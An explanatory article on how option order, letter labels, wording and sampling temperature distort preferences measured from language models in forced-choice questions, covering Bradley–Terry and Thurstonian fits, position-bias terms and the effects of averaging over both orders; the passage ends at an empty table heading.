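# How Option Order, Labels and Wording Change the Preferences Measured in Language Models

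## How preferences are elicited from a language model

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone favours by offering them choices and recording what they pick. Economists and psychologists devised it for people, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher describes two outcomes, asks the model which it prefers, repeats this for many other pairs, and fits a ranking or numerical scale to the answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Utility Engineering* and reported that OpenAI's model GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, a rate they computed from its choices across many pairs of outcomes.

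The answers also vary with details unrelated to the outcomes being compared, such as the order of the options, their letter labels, the wording and language of the question, the required answer format, and the amount of randomness in sampling. When these details change the answers a lot, a published ranking reflects the way the questions were asked as well as the model.

"Preference" in this literature means a pattern of choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that a model's behaviour looks as if it came from preference orderings, but they make no claim about the model's internal mechanism.

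### The forced-choice question

Mazeika and colleagues told the model that two options describe observations about the state of the world, then asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The prompt listed one outcome after "Option A" and another after "Option B", and ended with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice, a question that allows only the offered options as answers, so the model cannot reply that the two are equal or that it has no view.

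The outcomes were 500 short texts describing events that varied widely in importance, including "You receive a kayak", a ten per cent fall in global poverty, an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and a group of AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. The researchers showed pairs of these texts to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, all released before 2025.

This example uses invented counts to show how the researchers compare the kayak with another outcome from the list, "You receive a horse". They send the prompt ten times with the kayak as Option A, sampling at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that divides the model's scores for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before the program draws one. At 1 the program draws from the model's unmodified probabilities, so the ten answers can differ, whereas at 0 it always takes the most likely token. Suppose eight of the answers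 are "A", for the kayak. The researchers then swap the options, so that the horse is Option A, and send the new prompt ten times. This time four answers are for the kayak. Together, 12 of the 20 answers are for the kayak, which gives a probability of 0.60.

The 0.60 is the order-averaged probability, which is the chance of choosing an option, averaged over the two presentation orders with equal weight. Here it is the mean of 0.8 and 0.4. Pooling the counts gives the same result because each order contributed ten answers. If the model had answered "A" all twenty times, the order-averaged probability would have been 0.5.

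The kayak is the same in both orders, so it cannot explain the drop from 0.8 to 0.4. With ten draws in each order, chance alone could produce a good part of the drop. It could also come from a position effect, which is a change in the probability of choosing an option due to its place in the list, or a label effect, which is a change due to the option's name or letter. Swapping the options in this template cannot separate these two effects, because moving the kayak from first place to second also changes its letter from A to B.

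Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair twenty times would take about 2.5 million answers per model, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some pairs. They began with a random set in which every outcome appeared equally often and fitted a first scale to the answers. They then repeatedly added pairs whose fitted values were close and whose outcomes had so far appeared in few comparisons. These pairs are more informative than one like "kayak or asteroid", where the answer is easy to predict. This also means the data overrepresent near ties, which a small influence such as a position effect can decide.

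Later studies have kept the basic procedure and changed the details. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies it to questions of educational theory. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, cut the list to 50 outcomes so that they could ask about every pair, again ten times in each order. Chawla and colleagues also used 50 items per task, and presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, with randomly assigned identifiers instead of a fixed A and B.

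### From counts to scores

The counts give a number for each pair. To get a number for each option, researchers fit a statistical model, and two are in common use. The Bradley–Terry model gives option *i* a score *s<sub>i</sub>* and sets the probability of choosing *i* over *j* to

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The formula is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*). On that scale, the preference for *i* over *j* is the difference *s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*.

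The kayak beat the horse with probability 0.60, which is a log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Only differences between scores matter, so the horse can have a score of 0 and the kayak 0.41. Suppose that the horse beats "You receive $10" with probability 0.80. The log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39, so the ten dollars get a score of −1.39. The kayak's score is then about 1.79 higher than that of the ten dollars, so the model should choose the kayak over the ten dollars with probability 0.86, even though it was never asked to compare them. (In odds, 3 to 2 times 4 to 1 is 6 to 1.) With hundreds of options, no set of scores reproduces every count exactly, so the fitting program searches for the scores that make the observed counts most probable.

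Mazeika and colleagues used the other one, a Thurstonian model, which goes back to the psychometrician L. L. Thurstone's work of 1927. Each option's utility is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. At every comparison each option draws a value from its own distribution, and the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

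where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Let the means be 1.0 and 0.5 and the standard deviations 0.6 and 0.8. The denominator is 1, and the probability is Φ(0.5), or 0.69. If both standard deviations double, the denominator becomes 2 and the probability falls to Φ(0.25), or 0.60, although the means have not moved. A choice close to fifty-fifty can therefore come from two options of similar value or from two options whose values vary a lot from one draw to the next.

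*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), a paper on listening tests and similar judgments, treats the two models as the logistic and probit cases of one family of regression models. Their curves nearly coincide when all options have equal spreads. Neither formula has a term for an option's position or letter, so both models assume that these don't affect the choice. Both also place every option on a single scale. Chawla and colleagues dispute this assumption, having found that a mixture of several rankings often predicts a language model's choices better.

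### Cycles and held-out choices

A fitting program will return scores for any data, even coin tosses, so researchers need to check whether the scores are meaningful. They look for coherence, the degree to which choices fit a single ranking or utility function.

Preferences over a finite set of options fit a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. A cycle, in which someone prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, violates transitivity. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which had to pick which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma. It picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but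 showed a strong preference for picking the old woman over the athlete, so no ranking of the three fits its choices.

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. A person with such preferences will pay a little to exchange *z* for *y*, then *y* for *x*, then *x* for *z*, and ends up with *z* again but less money. Cycles also cause a problem for measurement, because they leave the researcher with no correct ranking to report.

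Mazeika and colleagues drew random sets of three outcomes and computed the probability that a model's choices among them form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. In the largest models they tested, the probability was below one per cent.

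The other check is held-out accuracy. The researcher fits the scores to some of the pairs and measures how often the higher-scored option is the one the model chose in the remaining pairs. If the kayak and the ten dollars were a held-out pair, the scores above would predict the kayak, which would be correct if the model chose it in more than half of its answers. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a study of whether fitted preferences carry over to effort on a task, required a held-out accuracy of 0.85 before testing a fit further, and all 28 of its fits met that requirement.

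This kind of accuracy depends only on which option won, not by how much, so a pair that the model splits 11 to 9 counts as much as one that it splits 20 to 0. Chawla and colleagues instead measured the squared error between the predicted and observed probabilities. They divided the pairs into five groups, keeping all comparisons of a pair in the same group, and held out each group in turn, so that each fit was tested only on pairs that were not used to produce it.

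### Where the swapped orders come from

Mazeika and colleagues borrowed the practice of asking in both orders from research on people, and they justify it by citing order effects in human experiments. Schwarz and Hippler (1991), in *Response Alternatives*, called the influence of response order "no news" and traced its documentation to 1951. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) had already complained that survey researchers had catalogued many such effects but had no general theory of them.

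The largest body of evidence on questions with two options comes from Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*. They analysed 548 experiments from 149 telephone surveys that the Gallup Organization ran between 1995 and 2000. In each experiment, about half of the respondents, selected at random, heard the two options in one order and the rest heard them in reverse. On average, respondents chose an option 2.19 percentage points more often when the interviewer read it last. This effect was statistically significant in 19.2 per cent of the experiments, and the opposite effect was significant in 1.8 per cent. The effect was larger for questions that were hard to understand, and it averaged 2.89 points among respondents who had not finished high school, compared with 0.57 among those with some college education.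 Holbrook and colleagues advised survey organizations to rotate the order of response choices routinely, which Gallup already did but, by their account, the vast majority did not.

A language model starts each query without memory of the last one, so researchers can give it both orders of every pair, as often as they like, and see for each pair whether the choice changed. Survey researchers can't expect two independent answers from a person who is asked the same question in both orders. They instead split the sample between the two orders, which shows only how far the order moves the group.

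### When a dependence is an artifact

Some changes to a question should change the answer. For example, raising the sum from $10 to $10,000 ought to change a choice between money and a kayak. An answer's dependence on a feature of the question is an artifact when changing that feature gives the chooser no reason to choose differently. Decision theory has long had a name for this idea, invariance, which means that two descriptions the decision maker would, on reflection, recognise as the same problem should lead to the same choice. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes invariance as so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it.

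Option order clearly passes this test, because the outcomes are the same whether the kayak is listed above or below the horse, and nothing in the prompt suggests that the first position means anything. The same is true of which option is labeled A and which is labeled B. Changing the sampling temperature does not change the question's text at all.

A change in wording can be a paraphrase or a framing. A paraphrase changes the words and keeps the meaning, as when "Which option do you prefer?" becomes "Which of these choices would you select?" A framing presents the same choice in a way that may change how a reader interprets it. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate framing with a 1982 study by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky, in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and its aftermath and all 100 live through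 radiation therapy. Others read that 10 die with surgery and none with radiation. The statistics were identical, but 18 per cent favoured radiation when given the survival figures and 44 per cent when given the mortality figures. The effect was as large among experienced physicians as among patients.

Tversky and Kahneman saw framing effects as a plain failure of rationality. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, think this judgment depends on two assumptions that are often false. The first is that the chooser has a complete ranking of the options. Someone may value a hat between $10 and $20 with no exact figure in mind. If they buy it at $15 under one description and decline under another, neither choice contradicts their preferences. The second assumption is that equivalent descriptions carry the same information. In ordinary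 conversation, people do not choose between "85% survive" and "15% die" at random, so a listener can learn something from the wording. McKenzie and colleagues add that many participants who see both versions do not consider different answers unreasonable, and that arguments for answering both the same way hardly change their minds.

Wording can carry information, and this point applies with some force to language models because they learned from text in which people chose their words for reasons. A model that answers two framings of a question differently may be responding to what each wording usually signals. Translation raises a similar doubt, because the language of a question is a clue to who is asking. The user's nationality is no reason for a model to change its answer about what it would itself prefer, but it may be a reason if the model takes its job to be answering as that user would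 like.

To test whether the surrounding task affects a model's choices, Trhlik and colleagues kept the pairs of options fixed and told the model that it was choosing between them while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. They found that the task affected the choices much more than paraphrasing or changing the temperature did. The model's preferences may differ from task to task. Alternatively, they may stay the same while the model's guess about what the user expects changes, since a first-person video script calls for the opinions of the person who will read it out. Trhlik and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which explanation is right, but argue that their main conclusion holds either way because a score from one setting does not carry over to another.

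They apply the same reasoning to the bare question. In their data, the models responded to this neutral prompt with formal, heavily hedged reasoning, much like a school essay, and its rankings were among the most divergent of the five. If they are right, the standard template is just another setting, and its scores describe the choices models make in that setting.

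## What averaging over the two orders does to the data

Asking about every pair in both orders puts each option in each slot equally often. Researchers commonly average the two results into one probability before fitting scores. Mazeika and colleagues did this, as did *Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on ranking texts with several language models as judges. Averaging cancels a constant bias towards one slot. It also changes the size of the measured preferences, which is easiest to see in a statistical model with a term for position.

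### A position term for the Bradley–Terry model

An extended version of the model includes a number *b* for the pull of the first slot:

$$\text{log-odds of } i \text{ over } j = \begin{cases} s_i - s_j + b & \text{if } i \text{ comes first} \\ s_i - s_j - b & \text{if } i \text{ comes second} \end{cases}$$

A positive *b* favours the option listed first, and a negative *b* favours the one listed second. In the usual template the first option is always labelled "A", so *b* combines the position and label effects.

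The statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver proposed this extension in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, write it with strengths instead of scores. The probability that *i* wins when it comes first is γπ<sub>i</sub>/(γπ<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>), where π is e<sup>s</sup> and γ is e<sup>b</sup>. They mention taste tests, in which tasters may favour a sample because it came first, and team sports, in which the home side usually has an advantage. Free software has long been able to fit the term. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a standard statistics package, lists a "home advantage" effect. A package from the University of Tübingen estimates a single order effect from counts of choices in the two orders.

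In the earlier example, the model chose the kayak 80 per cent of the time when it came first and 40 per cent when it came second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Half their sum is 0.49, which is the score gap between the kayak and the horse, and half their difference is 0.90, which is *b*. The model's bias towards the first slot was therefore stronger than its preference for the kayak, so its usual answer changed when the options were swapped. In the extended model, the more likely choice flips whenever the absolute value of *b* is larger than that of the score gap.

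A constant *b* affects near ties the most. With *b* = 2, the model picks the first of two equally scored options 88 per cent of the time, so swapping them changes an option's chance of being picked by 76 percentage points. The swap changes it by 26 points at a score gap of 3, and by 5 points at a gap of 5. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) fitted a position term to models' actual choices between two options and also found that the effect showed up mainly where the options were close in utility.

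### What averaging keeps

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, worked out what averaging does under this model. They study LLM judges, which are language models that researchers ask to pick the better of two responses, but the algebra is the same for kayaks and horses. Let Δ be the score gap *s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*. The order-averaged probability is

$$p_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta+b)}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta-b)}}\right]$$

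If the two options have equal scores, Δ is 0 and the two terms add up to 1 whatever *b* is, so the average is 0.5 and the lean towards one slot cancels out. If *i* has the higher score, the average is above 0.5 and rises as the gap grows. The order-averaged probability therefore always favours the option with the higher score, as Cai and colleagues prove.

This is a strong argument for averaging if a researcher only wants to know which of two options a model prefers. It also extends to a whole ranking if the researcher asks about every pair equally often. Of any two options, the one with the higher score then has the higher averaged probability of being chosen over each third option, so it wins more comparisons in total, and a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks options by their total wins.

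### What averaging loses

In this example, options X, Y and Z have scores of 3, 2 and 0, and *b* is 2. The table shows the chance that the model chooses the higher-scoring option in each pair.

| Pair | Score gap | Better option first | Better option second | Order-averaged probability | Log-odds of the average | Probability if *b* were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
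| Y and Z | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| X and Z | 3 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.83 | 0.95 |

All three averages lie closer to one half than they would without a position effect, because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities flattens near 0 and 1. When X comes first against Y, the position effect raises its probability only from 0.73 to 0.95, but when X comes second, the same effect lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27. Cai and colleagues prove that this shrinkage happens for every pair with unequal scores whenever *b* is not zero.

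Averaging also produces log-odds that don't add up, as Bradley–Terry scores require. The true gaps add up, since 1 + 2 = 3, but the two smaller averages, 0.45 and 1.05, sum to 1.50, and the largest is 1.83. No set of scores for X, Y and Z can reproduce all three averages. Cai and colleagues show that if *b* is not zero and the comparisons include a triangle, averaged data fit a single set of scores only by coincidence.

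They add that the misfit can be small, as it is in this example. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for the three averages have gaps of 0.53, 1.15 and 1.68, which give probabilities of 0.63, 0.76 and 0.84. Each is about two percentage points from the average it should match. With twenty answers per pair, sampling error is around ten points, so a researcher would not notice the misfit. Held-out accuracy would not reveal it either, because the fitted scores predict every winner correctly.

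The scores are much further off than the probabilities. The true gap between X and Z is three times the gap between X and Y, but in the log-odds of the averages the ratio is four, because averaging shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. This distorts any result that uses the distances between scores and not just their ranking.

Averaging can even change the ranking of options when a study asks about only some of the pairs. Suppose option P scores 3 more than a reference option R, and the researcher compares the two directly. With *b* = 2, P is 1.83 above R in log-odds after averaging. Another option, Q, scores 3.2 more than R, but the researcher compares each of them only with an option halfway between them. Each step of 1.6 shrinks to 0.79, so Q ends up 1.58 above R. The fit ranks P above Q, although the model prefers Q. Real designs usually link options through many chains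 of comparisons, which should make such reversals rarer, but a study that concentrates on close pairs, as Mazeika and colleagues did, relies on many of these short steps.

The Thurstonian model has the same weakness. Suppose the better option's mean utility is higher by one standard deviation of the difference between the two draws, and being listed first adds two standard deviations. The better option then wins with probability 0.999 when listed first and 0.16 when listed second. The average is 0.58, the same as for a lead of 0.2 standard deviations with no position effect. A Thurstonian fit can also raise the standard deviations of the utilities, which treats part of the position effect as random variation in the language model's preferences.

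### How large the shrinkage is in practice

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for how much averaging shrinks the log-odds. Let *D* be the share of first-slot choices minus the share of second-slot choices when the two options are equally good. For small score gaps, averaging multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − *D*². A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90 per cent of the time has a *D* of 0.8, so only 36 per cent of its response to quality differences remains. Weak biases cause little loss, because the loss depends on the square of *D*. At *b* = 0.5, where the model picks the first of two equal options 62 per cent of the time, 94 per cent remains. This falls to 79 per cent at *b* = 1 and 42 per cent at *b* = 2.

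They tested the rule on a dataset in which 18 LLM judges compared the responses of 45 language models. They estimated each judge's position effect on 594 questions. They then fitted the judge's sensitivity, the number that multiplies the score gap, on 198 other questions, once with the position term and once without. The ratio of the two sensitivities was usable for 15 judges. The observed ratios averaged 1.03 times the predicted ones, and their logarithms had a correlation of 0.99. For Meta's Llama-4-Scout, sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the fit included position. Because the position effects came from different questions, the match suggests that a judge's position bias carries over from one set of questions to another.

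Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of averaging the two orders. For the median judge, averaging preserved 93 per cent of the sensitivity found with a position term, but it preserved only 54 per cent for Llama-4-Scout and 71 per cent for Google's gemma-3n-E4B. Averaging therefore reduced sensitivity slightly for most of these judges and a lot for a few, and a researcher can't tell from the averaged data which judges were badly affected. For example, an averaged probability of 0.61 fits both a model with a score gap of 1 and a position effect *b* of 2, and a model with a gap of 0.45 and no position effect.

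If two language models have the same underlying preferences but one leans more towards the first slot, averaging over the two orders makes that model look less decisive. Liu and colleagues found this problem in rankings of judges. On the UltraFeedback dataset, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges for sensitivity when the fit left out position, and 15th when the fit included it.

Adding the position term also improved predictions of unseen judgments. It lowered log loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, by 14 to 23 per cent across four datasets. Much of that gain may come from predicting which slot a judge will pick in a given order, so it is weak evidence of better rankings. The only ranking example comes from a benchmark called MT-Bench, where the fit without position placed the model claude-v1 first and the fit with position placed GPT-4 first, as human voters did. That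 ranking included only six models, and the two fits differed only on the top two.

Averaging is still far better than using unbalanced orders. In one calculation by Liu and colleagues, with *b* = 1, the better response came first in 40 per cent of the comparisons, and a fit that ignored position recovered only 53 per cent of the true sensitivity. It would have recovered about 80 per cent if the better response had come first in half of them. Cai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with real judges. When they swapped the order in only 5 per cent of the comparisons, a fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while their fit with a position term stayed stable.

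### Different behaviour, same average

A model that always answers "A" behaves very differently from one that picks "A" or "B" at random with equal probability. But both have an order-averaged probability of 0.5 for every pair, so their averaged data are identical.

In the extended model, the coin-tosser has a score gap of 0 and a *b* of 0. The model that always answers "A" has a very large *b*, and its score gap could be almost anything. With a gap of 3 and a *b* of 10, for example, it would choose the better option only about once in a thousand answers when that option came second, so ten answers in each order would almost certainly all be "A". Other experiments are needed to decide whether such a model should count as indifferent.

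Fitting a position term doesn't help much here either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the judges Liu and colleagues studied, picked the first response in more than 99 per cent of judgments on swapped pairs, and its estimated sensitivity in the main test was zero even with the position term. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), a study of forced choices between values, calls such behaviour position lock. Its comparison of Korean and English prompts covers eight models and leaves out DeepSeek as position-locked, which at least avoids presenting the 0.5 as a balanced view.

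An averaged 0.5 also does not show how often the model has no preference. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that forced choices cannot reveal this. If the kayak wins 60 per cent of the answers, the model may prefer the kayak 60 per cent of the time and the horse 40 per cent. Or it may prefer the kayak 20 per cent of the time and otherwise have no preference, picking at random because it must answer. Both cases produce kayak answers at the same rate, so more trials cannot distinguish them. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose letting people who label the same pairs answer "tie".

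### When opposite leans cancel

Counting how often a model answers "A" over a whole study may miss a position effect, even if the share is close to 50 per cent. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows why. The paper studies multiple-choice tests, but its result is easiest to follow with two options.

If the model's choice between two options is the same in both orders, it answers "A" once and "B" once, so the pair adds equally to both totals. Only a pair whose choice flips can make the totals uneven, because the model then answers "A" twice or "B" twice. The unevenness of the totals therefore depends on how many pairs flip and how one-sided the flipping pairs are. Ok and colleagues prove an exact identity for any number of options, provided that each option appears equally often in every position:

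$$\text{spread of the pooled answer shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The spread is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. With two options, it is the distance of A's share from 0.5. The positional skew is the same quantity computed from only the flipping pairs.

Suppose 10 of the 100 pairs in a study flip, all towards "A". The skew is 0.5, the flip rate is 0.1, and the spread is 0.05, so the model answers "A" 55 per cent of the time. In another study of 100 pairs, 40 flip, 25 towards "A" and 15 towards "B". The skew is 0.125, the flip rate is 0.4, and the spread is again 0.05. If the 40 pairs had split 20 to 20, the model would have answered "A" exactly half the time, although its choice depended on order in 40 per cent of the pairs.

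Ok and colleagues found such a contrast between real models in their data on 41 models and 12 benchmarks. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a test of physical common sense and Llama-3.2-3B on a test of logic had nearly the same spread, but Qwen's came from few flips with a strong lean and Llama's from many flips with a weak lean. Unlike preference questions, these tests have correct answers, but the identity is arithmetic, so it applies to both.

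Adding one position term for the whole dataset works less well because of the same cancellation. If *b* is +3 for half of the pairs and −3 for the other half, a single fitted *b* will be near zero. Averaging still shrinks the preference in every pair, because the shrinkage depends on the size of *b*, not its sign. A study should therefore report the flip rate as well as the net lean.

### Three ways to use both orders without averaging probabilities

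To fit the position term *b*, the researcher keeps a separate count for each pair in each order and estimates *b* and the scores together with a logistic regression. Each row has +1 in one option's column, −1 in the other's, and +1 or −1 in an extra column for the order. Butler and Whelan describe how, in the maximum-likelihood fit, the expected number of wins for every option equals the observed number, as does the expected number of first-slot wins. The scores are then free of the position effect, as long as that effect is constant on the log-odds scale.

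*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this approach over average win rates as a minimum standard for pairwise evaluation, and its own analysis also lets the position effect differ between judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on where to place advertisements in chatbot responses, uses the Davidson–Beaver term and another for ties. The method requires data that record which option came first, so nobody can apply it to a published dataset that contains only averages.

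The fit can also fail when answers are too one-sided. If a language model always picks the first slot, the best-fitting *b* is infinite. Similarly, the scores in the ordinary model have no finite estimates if the options can be split into two groups, one of which won every comparison against the other.

A researcher can also average the log-odds, converting each order's probability into log-odds before taking the mean. Because *b* is added in one order and subtracted in the other, it cancels, and the mean is exactly the score gap. Cai et al. and Zhang et al. both prove this. For the kayak, the averaged log-odds of 0.49 correspond to a probability of 0.62, compared with 0.60 from the usual average. For X and Y in the table, the probability is 0.73 instead of 0.61. The method treats each pair separately, so *b* can differ between pairs.

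This method works poorly when answers are unanimous. If the kayak wins all ten times it is listed first, its log-odds in that position are infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to each side, which gives 3.04, but adding a whole answer gives 2.40, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice. Researchers avoid the problem when a model's developer lets them read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly. Fitting *b* for the whole dataset also works better when a few pairs are unanimous, because the other pairs help determine the scores.

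Ok and colleagues tested a related method on questions with three or more options. It multiplies each option's probabilities in an order and its reverse, then picks the option with the largest product. With two options, this is the same as picking the winner by averaged log-odds, because multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms. In their tests, the method removed about a third of the flips. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. With two options, the method always removes every flip because it combines both orders into a single answer, so the lack of flips is not evidence that the model had a stable preference.

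*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model only to pairs in which the same proposal won in both orders, and reports the other pairs separately. Four language models wrote research proposals on 200 topics, which gave 1,200 pairs, and an LLM judge compared each pair in both orders. The same proposal won both times in 950 pairs, which were classed as order-stable. The other 250 were classed as order-sensitive because the winner changed or the judge declared a tie in at least one order.

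Wang and colleagues argue that averaging would erase the information that the judge could not settle those 250 comparisons. Their data support this. In comparisons between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, its closest rival in the ranking, 72 of 200 pairs were order-sensitive. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, which finished last, only 16 were. The ranking stayed the same when they counted all the excluded pairs as ties. Assigning those pairs in the most damaging way could reverse the order within the top two and within the bottom two, but the top two still ranked above the bottom two.

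Dropping order-sensitive pairs changes the scale of the scores. Suppose the researcher takes one forced answer in each order and the two answers are independent. The odds of *i* winning both times rather than *j* winning both times are e<sup>Δ+b</sup> × e<sup>Δ−b</sup>, or e<sup>2Δ</sup>. The position term cancels, and the stable pairs have log-odds of exactly twice the score gap. These log-odds add up across pairs, so one set of scores can fit them, but they make the model look more decisive than it is. The method also discards a lot of data on near ties. With *b* = 2, about 71 per cent of comparisons at a score gap of 1 would be order-sensitive, against 27 per cent at a gap of 3.

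The doubling makes one-sided results more likely. Wang and colleagues decided in advance that if one model won nearly every stable comparison against another, they would rely on the ranking and not on the size of the scores. They also treat each pair as one observation, since counting the two orders as independent judgments would double the apparent sample size.

### When the data can identify a position term

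A parameter is identifiable if data with no sampling error would determine its value. If the model sees a pair in only one order, *b* is not identifiable. For example, if the kayak comes first and wins with log-odds of 1.39, the data determine only the sum of its score advantage and *b*. Asking about the pair in the other order gives a second equation, which makes *b* identifiable.

With more than two options, *b* can be identifiable even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose X is shown before Y, Y before Z, and X before Z. Each of the three log-odds contains one *b*, so adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels the scores and leaves *b*. Cai and colleagues give the general condition that the comparisons must link all the options and include at least one closed loop with a nonzero total. Each step around a loop counts as +1 if it goes from the option shown first to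 the one shown second, and −1 if it goes the other way. A pair shown in both orders forms a two-step loop with a total of 2.

The condition fails when a study compares prizes only with sums of money and always lists the prize first. A high share of "A" answers could then reflect a preference for the prizes or for the first slot, and collecting more answers in the same format would not show which. In the X, Y and Z example the condition holds, but the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the true log-odds add up. If the model's preferences contained a cycle, part of the cycle would appear in the fit as a position effect. Showing each pair in both orders measures *b* without that assumption, so it is worth doing even when it is not strictly necessary.

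Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons cannot separate an answer's quality from a bias that stays the same when the options swap places. For example, some judges prefer longer answers, and an answer's length is the same in either position. Moving a given amount per word from "bias" to "quality" leaves every predicted choice unchanged. In 48 sets of real judgments, every value of the length bias fitted equally well. When software returns a single "debiased" score in this situation, the researcher's starting assumptions determine which of the equally good fits it returns. Comparisons can separate position bias from quality because the same option appears first in one prompt and second in another.

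That advantage depends on limiting how *b* can vary. The Davidson–Beaver model uses one value for all pairs. This assumption can be tested by checking whether half the difference between the two log-odds is about the same for every pair, and it sometimes fails. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, built a model for chess in which the advantage of the order can be greater for stronger players. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes its position term as an average weighted by the study's design. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses one shared *b* to compute scores. It also fits a separate value for each feature that the judge assesses, but only to check how much the bias varies.

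If *b* can take any value for each pair, some gap and *b* will always fit the pair's two log-odds perfectly. Suppose that the log-odds of choosing *i* are 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second. The midpoint is 1, which suggests a modest preference for *i* and a shift of 2 toward whichever option comes first. But the order might matter only when *i* comes second, shifting the log-odds by 4 toward *j*, and the model would then prefer *i* by 3. Or it might matter only when *i* comes first, shifting them by 4 toward *i*, and the model would then prefer *j* by 1. All three accounts predict the same answers. Calling the midpoint the model's preference is therefore a definition that gives the two orders equal weight, and the data can't show whether it matches what the model would choose if neither option came first.

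Checking that the midpoints across many pairs fit a single set of scores does not remove this ambiguity. Butler and Whelan describe a version of the model in which each team has one strength at home and another away. Let the kayak score 2 when listed first and 0 when listed second, and let the horse score 1 in either position. The kayak wins by 1 when listed first and loses by 1 when listed second, so the midpoint is a tie. In this version, the midpoints always fit a single set of scores, the averages of each option's two values. A researcher could therefore find perfectly consistent midpoints and still have no evidence that the kayak has a value to the language model apart from its position in the list.

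## Experiments that swap the two options

Position effects became a known problem in 2023, when researchers began using language models to judge pairs of chatbot responses. The paper that introduced MT-Bench reported them in such comparisons, and other teams found them in multiple-choice tests and classification tasks. Several early studies suggested that order mattered mainly when the options were similar, so position seemed to break ties. Later experiments measured how strong the effect is, which position it favours, and how quickly it weakens as the options become less similar.

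### Paint colours and résumés

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked three small models (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3 8B) to choose a paint colour for a child's room and to pick the stronger of two job candidates. Each task had four quality tiers, and both options in a pair came from the same tier. The colours ranged from Ideal to Harsh. For GPT-4o-mini, the Ideal pair was Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue, and the Harsh pair was Onyx and Obsidian. The résumés, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, covered four professions and ranged from Best to Weak.

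The colour prompt named the two colours in a sentence, without labelling them with letters or numbers, and asked the model to reply with one of them. Swapping the colours therefore changed only their order. The résumé prompt numbered the candidates, but the model answered with a name.

Yin and colleagues asked about each colour pair 50 times in each order. They varied the names on the résumés, which gave 192 comparisons per tier for each model, half in each order. The table shows how often the models chose the first option at a temperature of 1. Because the orders were balanced, every figure would be about 50 per cent if position had no effect. The last row comes from a repeat of the colour test on a later, larger model.

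| Model and task | Highest tier | Second tier | Third tier | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
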